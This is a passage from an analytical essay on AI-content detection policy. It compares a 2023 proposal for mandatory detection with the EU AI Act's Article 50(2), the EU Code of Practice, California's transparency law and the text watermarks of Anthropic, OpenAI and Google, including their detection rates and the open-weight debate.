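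This proves less than it seems to. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart" information, and people can impart what they did not write. Someone who hands out another person's leaflet is expressing a view. If Joe asks a chatbot for the best case against a new motorway, agrees with it and posts it, he is using the chatbot to say something he believes. His readers also have an interest in receiving the argument, whoever wrote it.

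The argument also assumes that the platform knows how much Joe contributed, which a detector's score doesn't establish. When the score is wrong, the platform restricts fully human speech. Anonymity is a poor sign of low involvement, since people with unpopular opinions often have good reasons to hide their names.

The authors have better grounds for most of their measures. A label leaves the post up and adds information. A platform can downrank someone who posts thousands of items a day because of the volume, much as spam rules do, without making any claim about authorship. In the United States, a law that dictated the ranking would have to overcome more than Joe's objection, because the Supreme Court indicated in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) that a platform's own choices about what to show in its feed can be protected expression.

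### Text that people and AI write together

The authors do not want a detector to report a text as AI-generated if its writer only asked a chatbot to "tidy it up". Outside detectors are less dependable on texts that combine human and AI writing. *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content* (Luckhurst, 2026) describes a test of 81 essays in which Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays but struggled with the partly AI-written ones. Critic reported that GPTZero gave the Otago Vice-Chancellor's welcome email a score of 100% AI, while the university maintained that staff had only checked it with AI software.

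The provider can better judge how much of a text a person wrote because it has the prompts. Knott and colleagues suggest that when a person contributed a sizeable part, the provider could omit the watermark or provenance metadata, or leave the text out of its log. That would protect a student who asks only for better punctuation.

It would also open a loophole. A student could generate an essay with one chatbot and ask a second to tidy it up. The second provider would see a long text from the user and a few small changes, so it would leave the result unmarked. Enough small changes could also weaken the first provider's watermark. To close the loophole, the second provider would have to run the pasted text through other providers' detectors, which adds cost and sends the user's text to more companies.

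A harder problem is that the provider has to decide what counts as a sizeable human role without knowing which rules will apply to the text. The professor in the Sydney case had given Microsoft's Copilot 40,000 words of her own material, which it summarised before helping with first drafts. Her university called this a sophisticated and appropriate use and said that detectors like Pangram can't determine whether AI use was justified. The newspaper's owner, Nine, allows AI for research and ideas but forbids it for writing copy. A provider that treated the 40,000 words as a sizeable human role might have left the column unmarked, and the editor would have lacked the information needed to apply Nine's policy.

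It is still reasonable to leave spelling and grammar corrections unmarked, since few readers need to know about them. For other edits, recording the kind of help the AI gave would be better than just deciding whether to mark the text. The user could share that record with a teacher or editor in a dispute, so the provider would not have to reveal prompts to everyone who ran a check.

### Open-weight models and enforcement

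The most disputed recommendation is a ban on the open release of new frontier models, the most capable of their time. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can remove the code that supports detection. People trying to evade detection can also use the model to practise against detectors for other models. Knott and colleagues conclude that keeping frontier weights closed would do "a great deal" for detection.

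The argument is sound within its limits. A law can require a company to watermark the output of its own service, but it is hard to enforce on thousands of private copies of a model. Regulators also cannot recall a released model if they later discover that detection has failed.

The case for openness is also strong. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' notes to a company. Researchers can examine the model directly and test watermarks on it, as Krishna and colleagues did with GPT-2. A ban would concentrate control of the best models in a few companies, which under log-based detection would also hold records of what users had asked the models to write. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, whose analysis the authors cite as more equivocal, ask how much risk open models add beyond that of closed models and other existing tools. Open models add a real but limited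 risk to detection, because someone determined to evade it can already paraphrase a closed model's output.

The ban has become harder to defend. By late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and only months behind the strongest closed ones. A European or American ban would not stop Chinese developers from publishing models, and a ban anywhere would come too late for those already in circulation. Limiting the ban to "frontier" models is another weakness, and the group had already dropped a similar limit from its own rule in October 2023.

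A ban on open release could still slow the spread of the most persuasive generators, and worldwide agreement would make it far more effective. But detection alone seems too weak a reason to give up the benefits of openness, so supporters would need to cite other dangers of open release. A narrower rule could require companies that host open models for the public to support detection, as the makers of closed models would. It would cover people who find it inconvenient to run models at home, though not those who do so.

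Knott and colleagues would focus enforcement on large providers that do less than they could, and would inform open-source developers about the best available tools. Governments might pay some of the compliance costs, especially for small companies. The authors also want programs that paraphrase text or alter images to attach provenance metadata, although the makers of evasion tools have the least reason to comply. They suggest that some detection research results should perhaps stay out of public venues. Secrecy may delay evaders, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check detectors for the biases that the authors worry about.

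### Later work

Knott returned to the subject in January 2025 with two of his earlier co-authors, Susan Leavy and Dino Pedreschi, in *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?* They cited new evidence that detectors can work, including the accuracy of around 90% achieved by a tool the company TrueMedia used on political images during the 2024 US election campaign. They also took a firmer position on AI content that mimics recordings of real people or events, proposing to ban its publication except in reports about its circulation. They asked policymakers only to monitor what search engine companies do. They again sided against open weights but acknowledged that both camps had interesting arguments.

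Trotman was not an author of that post and seems to have published nothing on detection since the 2024 paper. His University of Otago publication list has two later entries, a workshop report on information retrieval for climate impact and a 2026 study of how clearly people write with their non-dominant hand.

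## What law and AI companies have done since

The European Union now requires providers of generative AI to make its output detectable, and California has required a free detector for AI-generated images, video and audio. Neither requires a public demonstration that detection works before a model is released, a condition that Trotman and his co-authors proposed in 2023.

### Article 50(2) of the AI Act

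Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark their outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the cost and the limits of each type of content. Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt, much as the 2023 proposal left out spell checkers.

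The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems new to the EU market. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The 2023 rule would have blocked a model's release if detection failed. The feasibility clause in Article 50(2) allows release as long as the provider has done what the state of the art permits, so a company may lawfully sell a model in the EU even if nobody can reliably detect its text. Knott and colleagues approved of this wording in 2024 because evaders may sometimes be ahead, and providers would then need time to catch up. They also read "state of the art" as including known attacks, so a watermark that fails against one would not comply. That reading is sensible, but the wording still gives up the strongest feature of their own rule, the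 block on release.

Article 50(2) also puts duties on more businesses than the proposal did, because it covers products built on another company's model. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the maker of a small game asked whether the game's scenes, written by Google's Gemini models, carried a watermark. One reply, apparently from Google staff, said they did not. A later reply corrected this, saying that the text did carry a watermark but Google had no public tool to check for it. The game maker may rely on Google's watermark to comply but cannot confirm that it works. The 2023 proposal would have left the duty with Google alone, which seems better when a business only rents a model, since the business cannot change how the model generates text.

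### The EU Code

Most of the practical detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (the EU Code), which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. According to the Commission's overview, six independent experts drafted it after consulting more than 187 participants. Providers who sign the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. The Commission explains that other providers must show the authorities that their own measures are adequate. The Code is therefore likely to become the usual standard.

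The Code by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues is much closer to the 2023 proposal than the Act is. Signatories must test their marking and detection before they put a system on the market, using varied content that, as far as possible, was not used in training. This resembles the demonstration that Trotman and his co-authors wanted. But until recognised benchmarks exist, each company tests against its own benchmarks, and it can choose whether to involve outside experts. The Code calls for "low error rates" but gives no figure, so "reliable" is almost as vague as it was in the proposal.

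It does settle what a provider must do if its detector later fails, which the proposal left open. Signatories must correct shortcomings that they or others substantiate. A replacement detector must still recognise content that the provider marked earlier, and a company that closes down must hand its detector to the authorities.

Detection is free in principle, but providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of items. They may never charge regulators, journalists, researchers or schools. The general public must be able to use the detector if they may see the system's output.

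Plain text is an exception. Because text watermarks are less reliable, Bontcheva and colleagues let signatories restrict the detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as fact-checkers and educational organisations. The restriction must end once better methods become the state of the art. Until then, someone who reads a suspicious post or hires a contractor to write a report may have no access, although the 2023 proposal was made for readers like these. The restriction does keep weak results away from people who might treat them as proof, and it makes it harder to reword a text until it passes. Trotman and his co-authors had proposed rate limits against such rewording in July 2023, and the Code also encourages them. Rate limits would have preserved public access, but they would not stop people from misreading results.

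By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can adopt a standard way of querying one another's detectors, run a shared tool, or place a readable "signpost" in the content showing the public which detector to use. The first two options resemble the aggregator in the 2023 proposal. A signpost avoids much of the aggregator's accumulation of false positives, because the user needs to run only one detector. But a mark that anyone can read is probably easier to find and remove than a secret one.

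The Code gives logging a much smaller role than Knott and colleagues might have hoped when they welcomed the mention of "logging methods" in the Act's preamble. Logging is an optional supplement under the Code, and a log alone is not enough to comply. Bontcheva and colleagues cite privacy, security, cost and the difficulty of searching at scale as problems with logging. A signatory that keeps a log must limit it to outputs, give users control over what it stores and for how long, and delete the data once it has served its purpose.

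These conditions address many of the privacy objections to logging, but they make it less effective for detection. A student who plans to hand in a generated essay could presumably decline to have it logged. Since the log excludes prompts, it could still make a student look guilty when she had only asked for corrections to her own essay.

The Code also makes classifiers optional, on the grounds that detection without a mark was not mature enough in June 2026. That judgment already looks doubtful for plain text.

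### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the Code's section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, Apple, Midjourney and xAI are not on the list, though Article 50(2) still binds any of them that provides a generator in the EU. Google signed with reservations. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) warned that overlapping labels and disclosures could confuse the people they are meant to help.

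The table compares what three of the signatories offer. Its sources are Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, an OpenAI help page and the replies in the Google forum thread.

| Company | Where it watermarks text | Who can check text | What anyone can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Worldwide, on supported Claude models | Eligible organisations and some business customers, in a private preview | Signed metadata in files |
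| Google | Text from the Gemini API, its service for developers | No public tool | Images, video and audio |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT in the EU; optional for API customers anywhere | Approved institutions that study text provenance | Images, audio and PDFs |

For images and audio, Google and OpenAI now provide roughly what the 2023 proposal asked for. Google's detector also recognises files from several other companies, including OpenAI, because they use the same watermark, SynthID.

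The public still lacks access to detectors for AI-generated text. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, argues that the EU's promise of clear information depends on detectors that most people can't use. This criticism is right about text but too harsh for images and audio. OpenAI's terms also look narrower than the Code it signed, under which signatories promise access to journalists, fact-checkers and educational organisations with a legitimate need. OpenAI currently accepts only institutions that study text provenance, the reliability of detection or how people understand the results, so a university that only wanted to check essays would not seem to qualify. Anthropic's list of eligible organisations follows the Code more closely.

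Both Anthropic and OpenAI say they added text watermarks to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI opened its image checker in May 2026 and extended it to audio in July, but it did not announce watermarks for text until October, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The company had reportedly debated for about two years whether to release a text detector, partly for fear of losing users to rivals. It introduced a text watermark once the law applied to its rivals as well, which supports the proposal's argument that a rule has to bind all providers.

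#### How the watermarks work and how often they work

The watermarks use choices between words that would serve equally well. Claude normally makes such a choice with a random number. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the preceding few words now supply the randomness, so anyone with the key can check whether the words fit the pattern. OpenAI's method, textGrain, creates several adjusted versions of the model's word probabilities that average out to the originals, and a key selects which one to use.

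Suppose a model is equally likely to use "big" or "large". One version might give them probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another 30% and 70%. Over many texts both words remain as common as before, but a detector with the key can identify which word each version favoured. In 200 such choices, watermarked text would contain about 140 favoured words on average, and other text about 100. The formula for z given earlier gives the watermarked text a score of 5.7, well above the usual threshold of 4. With only 20 such choices, the expected score is 1.8, which is weak evidence of a watermark. Short answers, factual passages and computer code therefore often carry no usable watermark, and the Code exempts text under 200 tokens, or about 150 English words.

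Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, says watermarking makes only very short texts worse. She was replying to critics who think any influence on word choice must harm the writing, according to a Euractiv report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Dino Pedreschi, one of the two leaders of the 2023 proposal, agreed with her. The evidence so far supports them. Anthropic reports that when Google DeepMind put watermarked text into part of Gemini's live traffic, users' ratings showed no significant difference.

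Detection is the weaker part. OpenAI tested its watermark with 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, it detected 69.0% of watermarked texts in Spanish, the best result, and 42.2% in Romanian, the worst. OpenAI could raise the lower rates by strengthening the watermark. If all 20 cheats in the earlier example of a class of 200 had used ChatGPT, the detector would catch about 14 of them at the Spanish rate or 8 at the Romanian rate, and would wrongly flag about two honest students. It would catch fewer cheats if they paraphrased the text.

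It is hard to see how OpenAI could have called this detector reliable in the demonstration that the 2023 rule required. General-purpose models did much better as classifiers in the test by Desai and colleagues, where the best one recognised 97% of fully AI-generated texts with almost no false positives. The two tests used different texts, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. The EU's insistence on an embedded mark may have steered companies towards the less sensitive method for plain text. But a watermark also identifies the provider, so it would make sense to use both methods.

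It is also hard to tell from a positive result how much the AI contributed. If a student writes an essay in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, Claude chooses every English word and the whole essay carries the watermark. If she asks Claude only to correct her punctuation, there may be nothing to detect. The Code allows but does not require providers to report what proportion of a text their system produced, which the 2023 authors wanted for long documents.

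Knott and colleagues predicted in 2024 that EU rules would improve detection elsewhere, because large companies often run the same generators everywhere. They were partly right. Anthropic watermarks text worldwide, but only because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI limits ChatGPT's text watermark to the EU, so an essay that a student at Otago generates with ChatGPT has no watermark.

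### The United States and China

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, such as watermarks. That October, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that called for a report on methods for labelling and detecting synthetic content, and for guidance to federal agencies. Knott and colleagues acknowledged that the order imposed no legal duty on companies, but they expected it to affect government purchasing and perhaps lawsuits. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

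The California Legislature went further with its *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), which required providers to offer a free tool that anyone could use to check whether the provider's system had created or altered an image, video or audio recording. This is the closest any of these laws has come to the free public detector in the 2023 proposal. But the requirement did not mention text, so it would not have helped the teacher with a suspicious essay.

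The act took effect on 2 August 2026, after an amendment, AB 853, delayed it by seven months. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI disclosure rules become operative* (2026), only state authorities can enforce it, and further duties for large online platforms, sites that host generators and makers of recording devices follow in 2027 and 2028. In *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools*, Gonzalez (2026) reported gaps in the detection tools companies had made available.

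Less than two months later, California changed the act again. SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026, rewrote the detection duties and removed the threshold of one million monthly users, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. The act now covers any generator that the public in California can use, however small its provider. Trotman and his co-authors also wanted their rule to cover more than the largest models.

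China acted earlier. Since January 2023, its rules on "deep synthesis" services have required providers to mark generated content and keep logs. Further rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels and hidden marks in file metadata, and make platforms check for those marks. These rules rely mainly on labels and on checks by companies, while the 2023 proposal would have let readers check content themselves.

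### Was the proposal influential?

Knott and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their proposal, along with "allied efforts", had been "influential in shaping some new legal and organisational directives". They cited the AI Act and Biden's order but did not identify a passage in either that came from their work.

In the American case, they point out that two co-authors, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified at a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, where much of the discussion concerned identifying AI content, and that Biden's order came afterwards. But the White House had announced the companies' promises on watermarks four days before the hearing, so the administration was already interested in the subject. The testimony may have strengthened that interest, but the order of events does not show that it did.

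The timing in Europe is less clear. The European Parliament voted for transparency duties on generative models in June 2023, a month before the group's first report. But the draft that the group discussed that year did not require providers to mark all their output, and the final Act does. The proposal could have contributed to this change, but so could many other things, since China already required marking and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had proposed a text watermark in 2022. Article 50(2) leaves out the proposal's most distinctive parts, a demonstration before release and a free tool for everyone, which suggests that the group did not strongly influence the article.

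The proposal is more likely to have influenced the EU Code, which includes testing before release, free detection and a way to query many detectors. Pedreschi, one of the proposal's leaders, was a vice-chair of the group that wrote the Code's rules for providers. Trotman was not among the six experts. It is unclear how much Pedreschi drew on the earlier work, but the drafters have publicly credited California's act. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), Bontcheva, Pedreschi and Christian Riess, the group's other vice-chair, said that the act had played "an instrumental role" in defining and negotiating the Code's rules on marking and detection. Their statement was for a Californian announcement, so it was likely to be generous to California, but it is more specific than anything the proposal's authors have said about their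 own influence.

Work on the Code began in September 2025, a year after Knott and colleagues made their claim. The best evidence that the group influenced policy therefore came after the claim, and it concerns a voluntary code rather than the laws they had in mind.
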